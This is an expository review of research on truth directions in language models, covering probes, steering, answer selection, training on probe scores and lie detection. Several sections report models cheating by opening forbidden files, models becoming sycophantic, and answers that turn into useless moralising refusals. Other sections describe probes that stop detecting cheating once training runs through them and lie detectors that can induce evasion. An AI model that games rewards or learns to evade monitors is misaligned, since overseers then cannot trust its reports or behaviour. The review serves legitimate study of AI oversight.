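A difference-in-means probe trained on the two affirmative sentences has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It separates those two sentences but scores the false negated sentence above the true one. With all four sentences, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the direction is (2, 0), and both true sentences score positive and both false ones negative.

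When t_G and t_P are perpendicular, as here, the affirmative-only probe gives a true negated sentence a score of 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), where the bars mean length. In the example this is 2(1 − 4) = −6. For negated sentences, the probe swaps true and false if t_P is longer, can't tell them apart if the lengths are equal, and works if t_G is longer.

Bürger and colleagues estimated t_G and t_P by least squares from activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, holding out one topic at a time for testing. Along t_G, true statements almost always ranked above false ones, whether affirmative or negated. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pattern in five other models.

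Other kinds of sentence might need further directions. To check, Bürger and colleagues averaged the true and the false activations for each topic, which removes most variation unrelated to truth, and looked for the main directions of variation among these averages. For affirmative and negated statements, two directions accounted for over 60% of the variation. No third direction stood out when they added German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or". But after they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false city statements, though it no longer worked on other topics. So the model must also have features that track truth within a single topic, and Bürger and colleagues claim only that truth has at least two dimensions.

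Their classifier, which uses t_G and a correction for polarity, averaged 94% accuracy on unseen topics. Ordinary logistic regression reached 95% with the same balanced training data. So for new topics, including negated sentences in the training data mattered more than modeling the two directions explicitly. Modeling them explicitly was more useful on sentences joined by "and" or "or" and on role-played lies.

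### Layer and model size

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that the two-direction pattern changes with depth. Their probes for simple city statements ranked negated statements backwards from layer 4 to layer 10, then began to rank them correctly in the middle layers.

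They also measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G explained more while t_P was fading. These shares should be roughly proportional to the squared lengths in the formula above, so the formula fits the reversal in early layers and the recovery later. The model seems to first represent whether the city and country belong together and only later incorporate the "not". This suggests that the two equally strong directions at layer 12 are a stage in the computation rather than a permanent feature of how the model represents truth.

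Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that whether probes fail on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. The probes failed on every topic in the two 7-billion-parameter models. They succeeded on four topics in the models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, on five in the 70-billion-parameter base model, and on all six in its instruction-trained version. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models.

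This is weaker support for one consistent truth direction than it sounds, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also used layers 12 and 13 for the two 8-billion-parameter models, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. A later layer might have given better results, so the apparent effect of model capability could partly be due to the choice of layer.

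As a control, Bao and colleagues replaced the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes on its activations for statements about animals. These probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model. The trained model's probes therefore rely on something it learned in training, though the experiment doesn't show that this is truth.

### Statements that take several steps to check

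Negation adds one step to a lookup. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks to see what happens when a statement takes more work to check. Six used the same facts about where cities are, so a failure on the harder ones couldn't come from missing knowledge of geography:

- a plain statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France"
- a negated statement
- two statements joined by "and"
- a count over two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille"
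- a count over five cities
- a count for two countries at once, over six cities

The other three tasks were equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

At layer 25, the probe trained on plain statements also worked on negated statements, joined statements and counts over two cities, but it failed on the longer lists. This is probably because a model can check the two-city statement without counting, by looking up whether both cities are in France. On five-city lists, a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. In a separate test with lists of two to five cities, most of the drop came between two cities and three.

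The arithmetic results were similar. Probes trained on equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two, and worse still with three. Probes trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. Surprisingly, the one-operation probes worked well on simple facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96, so the activations for sums and facts must have something in common. Poulis and colleagues found the same limit on harder factual tasks in all four Llama and Gemma models they tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

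These failures may occur because the model stores the result of a count along a different direction, which would explain why a probe trained on five-city lists did better than one trained on two-city lists. Or the model may not have worked out the answer by the end of the sentence, in which case there is nothing for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so it isn't clear how much each explanation contributes. The harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the results too.

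### One dataset or forty

A probe trained on one kind of question often fails on other kinds. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA. It was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on TruthfulQA and the same average on the other eight.

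They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 types of task. They trained a probe on most of the tasks and tested it on three they had left out: completing sentences, answering short factual questions and summarising. It was about 70% accurate, 14 percentage points better than the earlier type of probe trained on one dataset. Variety mattered more than quantity, since an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for the probe to perform well.

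Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that models may have a universal representation of truthfulness. An accuracy of 70% on unfamiliar tasks is better than chance but far below what probes achieve on familiar ones. The probe also combined the outputs of many attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens, so different heads could have supplied different narrow features. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote many of the false answers, so the probe might have learned partly to recognise their style.

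In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) concluded instead that each kind of task has its own truth direction. They trained a separate linear probe on each of several datasets, including two sets of general-knowledge questions, and tested it on the others. The probes transferred poorly, and their directions were close to perpendicular.

*Correctness Is a Direction* reports similar angles for multiple-choice questions. It measures the cosine similarity between directions for ARC (a science exam), biology questions from MMLU (a collection of exams), and TruthfulQA. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

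Directions this far apart can still transfer. In the same paper's results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the ARC and MMLU directions had a cosine below 0.16. Yet choosing answers with the ARC direction raised accuracy on MMLU biology by 20 percentage points over choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction added only 5 points, while a direction computed from TruthfulQA examples added 42.

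### How perpendicular directions can agree

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain why ordinary cosine similarity can mislead. It gives every dimension of the activation equal weight, although activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. The weights that a probe gives to the nearly constant directions can make it look very different from another probe while having almost no effect on its scores. Ying and colleagues use a corrected measure:

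cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples.

Suppose an activation has two independent entries, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, but their corrected cosine is (100 − 0.01) / (100 + 0.01) ≈ 0.9998. The probes would rank nearly all examples in the same order, because only the first entry varies enough to matter.

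In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Ying and colleagues studied, activations have 8,192 entries but vary substantially along fewer than 100 directions. The corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while ordinary cosine explained 56%. It can't predict whether a probe will work in a new domain that has no labels, because it compares two probes and one of them must be trained on labels from that domain. Azizian and colleagues' probes still transferred poorly, but the corrected measure shows that the right angles between their directions were not good evidence of separate kinds of truth.

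### General and specific directions together

Ying and colleagues argue that a model can have both general and narrow truth directions. A probe trained on one domain, meaning one kind of truth or lying, may find a mixture of the two. If the narrow part dominates, the probe will fail in other domains even though the model also has a general direction.

A probe trained on true and false statements for one kind of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four. None of these probes worked on a dataset of sycophantic answers, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

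To separate general directions from narrow ones, they used a procedure that repeatedly removes information. They first train a probe on all the domains and scale its direction v to length 1. They then remove that direction from every activation r:

r′ = r − (v·r)v

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and r = (2, 1), then v·r = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The new activation is r − 2v = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 along v. Since every activation now scores zero along v, the next probe has to find a different direction. Ying and colleagues extracted five general directions in this way. They then did the same for groups of related domains, to remove directions that only some domains share. Finally, they trained probes on one domain at a time, using what was left of the activations.

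The first general direction labelled between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. Accuracy was lowest on logical statements and highest on a test in which a model playing a stock trader lies about insider trading. The next four general directions also worked across all the domains, so the general direction isn't unique. The directions from the last step remained accurate in their own domain but were close to chance in the others.

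In another experiment, they erased everything in the activations that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the other kinds. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own kind, but they transferred to only some of the other kinds and no longer to all of them. This suggests that some kinds of truth also share directions that the others don't.

This explains how Liu and colleagues could find a shared component while Azizian and colleagues found mostly separate directions. It is less helpful for checking a new kind of claim. Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on new examples from domains it had trained on, whereas Liu and colleagues left whole tasks out of training and got about 70% accuracy on them. Ying and colleagues also note that a joint probe may succeed by adding up several narrow features. They recommend training on data as varied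 as possible, but warn that it may still not cover every kind of deception.

Further training can also make the directions less similar. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, and 0.62 in the version trained as an assistant. The other Llama and Qwen models showed a similar difference, although for Qwen it appeared only with a stronger penalty on large weights.

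### Instructions, wording and premises

The direction also depends on the text around a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared a plain statement with the same statement in a question: "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:". For simple facts, the directions from the two versions were almost perpendicular by ordinary cosine similarity. That measure can mislead, so their transfer results are more informative. At some layers, probes trained on plain statements did much worse on the question version. Differently worded questions gave similar directions, so the presence of a question mattered more than its exact wording.

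Asking a question also made some probes more general. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred poorly to simple facts when the prompt had no question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when it did. Replacing the question with "Green table running bright" did not improve transfer in this way. Asking the question without the final "Answer:" hardly changed the direction. The activation at "Answer:" may already contain the "yes" or "no" the model is about to give, which would be similar for statements about arithmetic and about cities. In the Gemma models, the question mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks.

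The format of an answer can matter too. *Correctness Is a Direction* uses the ARC direction, which comes from short exam answers, to choose among five free-form answers from a model to each trivia question. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers. Picking a correct answer whenever one of the five was correct would have reached 46.7%. The paper attributes the failure to the longer, more varied form of these answers.

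Haller and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly in 2025 by corrupting the statements. Poulis and colleagues cite this work as further evidence that truth probes are more fragile than researchers had assumed.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) placed a premise before the statement and found that this could change the probe's output. Whether such a change is an error depends on what the probe is for. If a user's false claim makes a probe label another false claim as true, the probe is no use for checking facts. But to check a summary of a report that the model has just read, the probe's output has to depend on the earlier text.

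### Different meanings of "true"

Some of the disagreement arises because the datasets label different things. Bürger, Bao, Poulis and their colleagues labelled whether a statement the model reads is true. Poulis and colleagues place the work by Azizian and colleagues in a separate line of research, on whether a model's own answers are correct. A probe might predict correctness from signs that the question is easy or the model is confident, and those signs could well differ between tasks. Poor transfer between such probes is therefore weak evidence against a truth direction shared by statements about cities and statements about Spanish words.

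Ying and colleagues used "true" more broadly, counting "Peter Pan can fly" as true because it is true in the story. They also built a dataset in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against the request and counts as a lie. On this dataset, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked whether the model does what the user expects would have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

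Definitions can't explain the failures on negation and counting, because nobody disputes that Paris is not in Australia. The negation failure came from training only on affirmative sentences and from probing layers where t_P was stronger. It was worse in less capable models. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences, or using a later layer, largely fixed it. Poulis and colleagues found no similar fix for counting. Neither asking a question nor training on two-city lists made the probes reliable on longer lists.

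## Can a truth direction make a model more truthful?

A probe can detect a distinction that the rest of the network doesn't use. A truth direction of that kind might still be useful for monitoring, but pushing activations along it wouldn't change what the model writes. If the model does use the direction, people could push the model towards truthful answers while it runs, or reward it during training for answers that score well on the probe.

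### Does the model use the direction?

Marks and Tegmark tested this by changing a model's activations and recording how its verdicts changed. Each prompt contained two solved examples, such as the claim that the Spanish word "fruta" means "goat" (labelled "FALSE"), and then a new claim for the model to judge. While the model processed the new claim, they added a truth direction θ to the activations at the claim's last word and full stop, or subtracted it from them. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. They had computed the directions from statements about cities or numbers, so the experiment also tested whether the directions worked on a different topic.

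Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect of adding θ to false claims is

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Suppose D is 0.8 for true claims and −0.6 for false ones, and adding θ raises D for false claims to 0.5. The effect is (0.5 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.79. An effect of 0 means the verdicts didn't change, and 1 means the model labels false claims true as confidently as it normally does true ones. Subtracting θ while the model processes true claims gives a corresponding figure for shifting its verdicts from true to false.

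These are the effects for directions computed from city statements and their negations, and for one computed from likely and unlikely text that states no facts:

| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
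| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Across all the directions derived from true and false statements, difference in means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. But the three methods classified the Spanish translations with about equal accuracy, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly its direction affects the model.

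The likelihood direction, in the last row of the table, is a poor guide to truth in general, but it still changed many verdicts. Truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated in these translations, so pushing the activation towards "probable" may have been enough to push the verdict towards "TRUE". A large effect therefore shows that the model uses something along the direction, but that something may not be truth. Repeating the test on negated translations, where true statements tend to be improbable, would better separate truth from probability.

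Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate on Spanish words, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the false-to-true effect of the difference in means from 0.71 to 0.26. This result also has no clear explanation.

Marks and Tegmark's test also doesn't make a model more truthful, since a model that now judges "fruta" to mean "goat" has become less accurate. They showed that a direction can control how a model judges statements it reads, but a truthful model has to produce true statements itself.

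### What would count as a belief?

Whether a model uses a representation also matters for whether anyone should call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the representation mostly matches the facts.
- **Coherence:** its values for related statements fit together, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out as probable.
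- **Uniformity:** the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model's output depends on the representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Many structures inside a model could approximately satisfy the coherence that current probes look for, even across a wide range of sentences. This fits the proof by Farquhar and colleagues that any yes-no feature can satisfy CCS. Models can represent truth more or less uniformly across domains, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall in the middle. Uniformity matters in practice because a highly uniform representation would let people read a model's beliefs in areas where they have no labels. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that on some philosophical accounts, having a belief doesn't require an internal representation at all.

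Truth directions do fairly well on accuracy and use for simple statements about cities and vocabulary. Their uniformity is limited, since probes trained on simple facts fail on longer counting tasks. It is too early to say that anyone has found where a model stores its beliefs in general.

### Steering a model while it writes

Activation steering applies the same kind of push while a model generates text:

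r′ = r + αv

Here r is the activation, v is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The later layers use r′ in place of r, and the model's parameters don't change. The user has to choose which layer and tokens to modify, and how strongly. A weak push may have no effect, and a strong one can change much more than the intended property.

Li and colleagues applied this idea to truthfulness in 2023 with inference-time intervention. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes how they trained a logistic regression probe on each attention head, kept the heads whose probes were most accurate on held-out data, and shifted only those heads' outputs. They tried shifting along the logistic regression weights, a CCS direction and the difference in means. The difference in means was clearly the most effective, an early sign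 that a good probe may be a poor steering direction.

In the same year, Zou and colleagues looked for an honesty direction in work they called representation engineering. They recorded a model's activations as it did the same task honestly and dishonestly, and extracted a direction from the differences. *The Road To Honest AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that adding the direction made the model answer more honestly even when the prompt told it to lie, and subtracting it made the model lie more. Steering can also have unexpected side effects. In the same work, making a model "happier" also made it more willing to go along with dangerous plans.

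The essay also reports that the honesty score falls when a model makes things up. It concludes that such a model is lying, but the evidence doesn't establish this. A direction computed from honest and dishonest answers might also respond to low confidence, and a model can be unsure of an answer without believing it to be false.

Even a perfect honesty direction would not correct errors a model has learned. For example, a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would still give that answer.

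### The best probe is usually not the best push

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading and steering more carefully. They studied three models from different developers, with 8, 9 and 12 billion parameters, and built a series of directions between the corrected and the plain difference in means:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ

As before, θ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance within the groups. I is the identity matrix. When λ = 0, the formula gives the corrected rule, Σ⁻¹θ, and as λ grows, its direction approaches that of θ. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the corrected rule gave r₂ a weight of −0.8 times that of r₁. With λ = 1 the ratio is −0.4, and with λ = 10 about −0.07.

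A stronger push changes more of the model's behaviour, so comparing directions at arbitrary strengths would be unfair. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. This controls for disturbance to unrelated text, but two directions could still disturb the task itself by different amounts.

In all three models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment, the two concepts tested, had λ close to the average variance per entry of the activation, which is 1 in the example. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction widened the gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one 21 to 64% as much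 as steering along the plain difference. Steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

The example shows why this can happen. Truth changes only r₁ there, so the part of a push that goes into r₂ has nothing to do with truth.

The plain difference doesn't always steer better, though. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, it steered deception better than logistic regression did, but logistic regression was better for sycophancy. The best layer for steering was also sometimes much earlier than the best layer for detection. Steering sometimes changed how a model judged a text without changing how it behaved, so the result depended on the choice of steering test.

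Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC. The transferred difference in means kept 44 to 93% of its steering effect, usually a smaller share than the probes kept of their AUROC. A direction that still detects a property in a new model may therefore be much less effective at changing it.

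### Steering towards "I don't know"

A model can become more truthful by correcting its answers or by admitting that it doesn't know. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. Each model gave its default answer and five randomly sampled answers to each question, and could say "I don't know". They defined an "unknown" direction as the average activation for questions where none of the six answers was correct, minus the average for the other questions.

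Some wrong answers were much more stable than others. If none of the six answers was correct, the researchers called the default answer a confident error if it came up in at least four of the five samples, and an uncertain error if it came up in at most two. The table shows how many more of the answers in each group became "I don't know" under steering, in percentage points:

| Original answer | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
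|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident error | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answer | 7 | 3 | 1 |

A random direction that disturbed neutral text by the same amount raised abstention on uncertain errors by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so the choice of direction mattered. But steering barely affected confident errors, which users are least likely to notice. Sampling a few answers and checking whether they agree would also have flagged many of the errors that steering removed.

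Steering didn't seem to bring out hidden knowledge either. For some questions, a model's default answer was wrong but at least one of its sampled answers was right. Steering corrected 11% of these in Llama and 3% in each of the other models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random direction. Each model had only 33 to 71 such questions, so these percentages are imprecise.

Steering only on questions that a probe flags can reduce the loss of correct answers. With this method, Llama lost 2 points of correct answers instead of 7 and kept 65% of the improvement on uncertain errors, while Qwen lost 0.8 points instead of 3 and kept 84%. The researchers had decided in advance that a method should keep at least 80% of the improvement with no more than half the loss. The probe met this standard only in Qwen. Using the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer to choose when to steer met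 it only in Llama, so neither signal was better in every model.

### Choosing among answers

Steering changes the model's computation, which always risks side effects. A direction can also improve answers without touching the model, by choosing among candidates. *Correctness Is a Direction* computes its direction δ from fifty questions with known answers, using activations from a layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. For each new question Q, the model reads the question together with one candidate answer Aᵢ at a time, and each candidate gets the score

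sᵢ = δ · r(Q, Aᵢ)

where r is the activation at the final token, scaled to length 1. The candidate with the highest score wins.

On ARC, the science exam, this raised accuracy from 35.0% to 44.7% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, from 41.0% to 61.1% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, and from 44.4% to 66.5% in a Gemma model with 2 billion. The lower figures come from picking the answer the model gives the highest probability, which is a weak baseline because an answer's probability also depends on its length and how common its words are. A logistic regression probe trained on the same fifty examples did about as well as the direction, so the improvement comes from using the activations, not from this particular way of fitting.

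The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, where five models picked the right answer 29 to 40% of the time by probability and 72 to 81% of the time using a direction computed from other TruthfulQA questions. These gains probably overstate how well the direction tracks truth. Picking by probability works especially badly on questions about common misconceptions, and a direction computed from fifty examples could reflect the fact that the correct answers tend to deny something. The ARC direction, which could not reflect this pattern, helped much less.

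Choosing between answers to the same question is also easier than judging a single answer. The direction had an AUROC of 0.69 for judging whether an individual answer was correct, compared with 0.58 for the answer's probability. Scores for different questions vary for reasons unrelated to correctness, and this variation cancels only when all the candidates answer the same question. Selection also needs at least one correct candidate. As the trivia results showed, a direction from short exam answers doesn't help with a model's free-form answers.

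### Training on a probe's reading

Steering and selection have to be applied every time the model runs. Training can make the change permanent. In the usual set-up, a model attempts a task several times and receives a reward R for each attempt. A probe reads the activations from each attempt and produces a score s for some unwanted property, such as dishonesty. Training then uses

R′ = R − λs

and makes the attempts with above-average R′ more likely. Here λ sets how much the probe's score counts. The probe affects the model only through which attempts training favours. Developers can also let training pass through the probe, which means that it adjusts the model's activations directly to improve the score. That gives a stronger signal, but it also puts direct pressure on the numbers the probe reads.

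Training a model to score better on a probe is meant to stop the behaviour the probe detects, but the model may instead learn to do the same thing in a form the probe misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used lie detectors in preference learning, which trains a model on judgements about which of two replies is better, and reported that this can lead to either outcome. A falling lie-detector score during training is therefore not enough to show that a model has become honest.

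The closest test of training on a truth direction comes from Goodfire, a company that studies and sells tools for reading models' internals. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used internal features linked to factuality as rewards to reduce hallucinations, or made-up claims. Goodfire, reporting on its own method, says in an announcement of the same title that hallucinations fell without unwanted effects elsewhere and that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards.

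A larger Goodfire study followed in November 2026. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of training language models with up to 32 billion parameters on internal signals. The properties it targeted included a form of cheating, but not truth or honesty.

Qwen3.5-9B was trained on a puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target. The exact target was in a separate file, which the instructions told the model not to open. Ordinary training rewarded the model for any correct solution, even if it had opened the file. Within ten training updates, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%.

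The researchers then standardised a probe's score for cheating within each group of 32 attempts, multiplied it by λ = 0.4 and subtracted the result from the reward. Suppose an attempt solves the puzzle and earns a reward of 1. If its cheating score is two standard deviations above the group's average, its new reward is 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. If the score is half a standard deviation below average, the new reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. Cheating nearly disappeared, and the models solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file. Simply discarding the attempts that cheated worked in only one of three runs.

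The number puzzle had an easy honest solution because the target was always the lowest number in the range, so the high success rate partly reflects the models learning that rule. A test on chess puzzles, which the models hadn't trained on, is more informative. The original model opened a forbidden file of best moves in 30% of the chess puzzles. Ordinary training on the number puzzle raised this to 99%, while training with the probe lowered it to at most 0.4%. The models trained with a probe solved 48 to 71% of the chess puzzles honestly, and the original model solved 26%.

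In a different experiment, the aim was to stop a model from basing its preferences on sycophancy. Training on pairs of better and worse replies had made OLMo models more sycophantic, although a language model used as a judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the pairs. Removing suspicious pairs helped little. Fel and colleagues instead added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ[(g·v)(r·v)]²

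Here v is the sycophancy direction, r is the activation, and g measures how the model's preference between replies would change if the activation changed slightly. The penalty is zero if moving along v has no effect on the preference, or if the activation has no component along v. With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its earlier level while the model kept most of the improvement in its other abilities. The method worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

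### Does the probe still work afterwards?

Fel and colleagues also measured whether the original probes could still detect the targeted property after training. The table shows balanced accuracy for cheating, where guessing gives 0.5, and AUROC for harmful answers, which they targeted in a separate experiment:

| | Cheating | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
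| Original probe, after use as a reward only | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Original probe, after training through the probe | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| New probe, after training through the probe | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

Training through the probe nearly destroyed the original detector for cheating, even though the cheating had stopped. Using the probe only as a reward damaged it much less. In both cases, a newly trained linear probe could still find the information in the activations. For sycophancy, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and a new probe separated the examples perfectly.

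The new probes needed labelled examples of the property, which the researchers had because they knew what they were looking for. To test the cheating probes, they also had the trained models process old attempts written by the original model. This tests whether a probe still detects familiar cheating, but not whether it would detect a new kind that the trained model might produce.

A model can also behave badly while the probe still works. When Fel and colleagues trained for longer against harmful answers, the models began to produce long moralising passages or repeat refusals. These answers scored low for harmfulness but were useless.

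Booth reports in TIME (*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*) that the tested models were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether their mostly favourable monitoring results will hold at frontier scale and over longer training.

### Should developers train on their detectors?

Supporters of training on internal signals argue that these signals might distinguish a model that solves a problem properly from one that cheats unnoticed, which rewards for results can't do. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that some requirements, such as doing something for the right reasons, may be much easier to specify with a model's internals than with its outputs. For truthfulness, this could mean rewarding a model for saying what it represents as true instead of what a human rater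 finds convincing, since raters can't reward accuracy on questions they can't check.

The objection is that a detector is most useful as evidence when training hasn't targeted it. Researchers keep test statements out of a probe's training data for the same reason. If a model was never trained against a lie detector, a low score is some evidence that it isn't lying. After training to lower that score, a low score may only show that the model has learned to get one. This can happen without the model intending to hide anything. Fel and colleagues avoid the word "obfuscation" because it suggests such an intention, when training only favours whatever changes improve the score.

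Some critics call training on internal signals "the most forbidden technique", but not all of them oppose studying it. One reader of the essay objected specifically to helping leading AI companies use it on their models, because people need interpretability tools as a held-out test of alignment. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this question because it rents its tools to other AI companies.

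Fel and colleagues reply that the loss of a detector follows patterns that researchers can study and often detect with a new probe. They add that ordinary training can also weaken monitoring, for example when developers adjust rewards after noticing misbehaviour. They don't claim to have found every way monitoring can fail. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum discussion of the company's plans, one participant thinks that some ways of connecting internal signals to rewards would make matters worse, but that good ways probably exist, because human compassion seems to depend on such a connection and usually lasts for life. The participant thinks finding a safe version will take a theory that nobody has developed yet.

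The experiments support using a probe as a reward rather than backpropagating through it, and testing the original probe again after training. They are less reassuring for truth probes than for probes that detect cheating. Researchers can check whether a model opened a forbidden file, so they can always label new examples and train another probe. On questions that nobody can answer, they would have no labels for training a new truth probe and no independent way to tell that the old one had stopped working.

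## Can probes catch a model that says what it does not believe?

Most tests of truth probes use statements that researchers know to be true or false. To test lie detection, researchers also need to know what the model believes, and they need examples of real lies. Developers train assistants to be honest, so researchers usually have to produce lies by instructing a model to deceive or retraining it.

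Neither method is reliable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, give the example of retraining a model to claim that the sky is green. The model might still represent the sky as blue, but it might instead now believe the claim or have learned the sentence as a reflex. A lie detector that doesn't flag the claim has missed a lie only if the model still represents the sky as blue.

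### Alice's answers and Bob's answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe can recover the right answer from a model that has learned to give a wrong one, which is a narrower problem than lying. They took eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and retrained each one separately on 12 sets of yes-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts the result of an addition only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

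The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. Alice's answers are correct, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect the correct answer or to predict the model's output. A probe that had learned to predict the output would repeat Bob's mistakes on his prompts.

The probes mostly tracked the correct answer in the middle layers but sometimes followed the model's output in later ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's improvement over guessing on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, which is 0.40 above guessing, the first layer to reach 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88 qualifies. This rule needs no labels for Bob's prompts.

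The hardest test combined two difficulties. The probes learned only from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then had to classify the hardest quarter of Bob's. To grade them, the researchers computed

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is an AUROC of 0.53, which a probe trained to copy Bob's answers gets when predicting the correct ones. The ceiling is 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, so it recovered 0.26 of the 0.34 gap, or about three quarters. When it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

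| Method | Share recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference in means | 69% |
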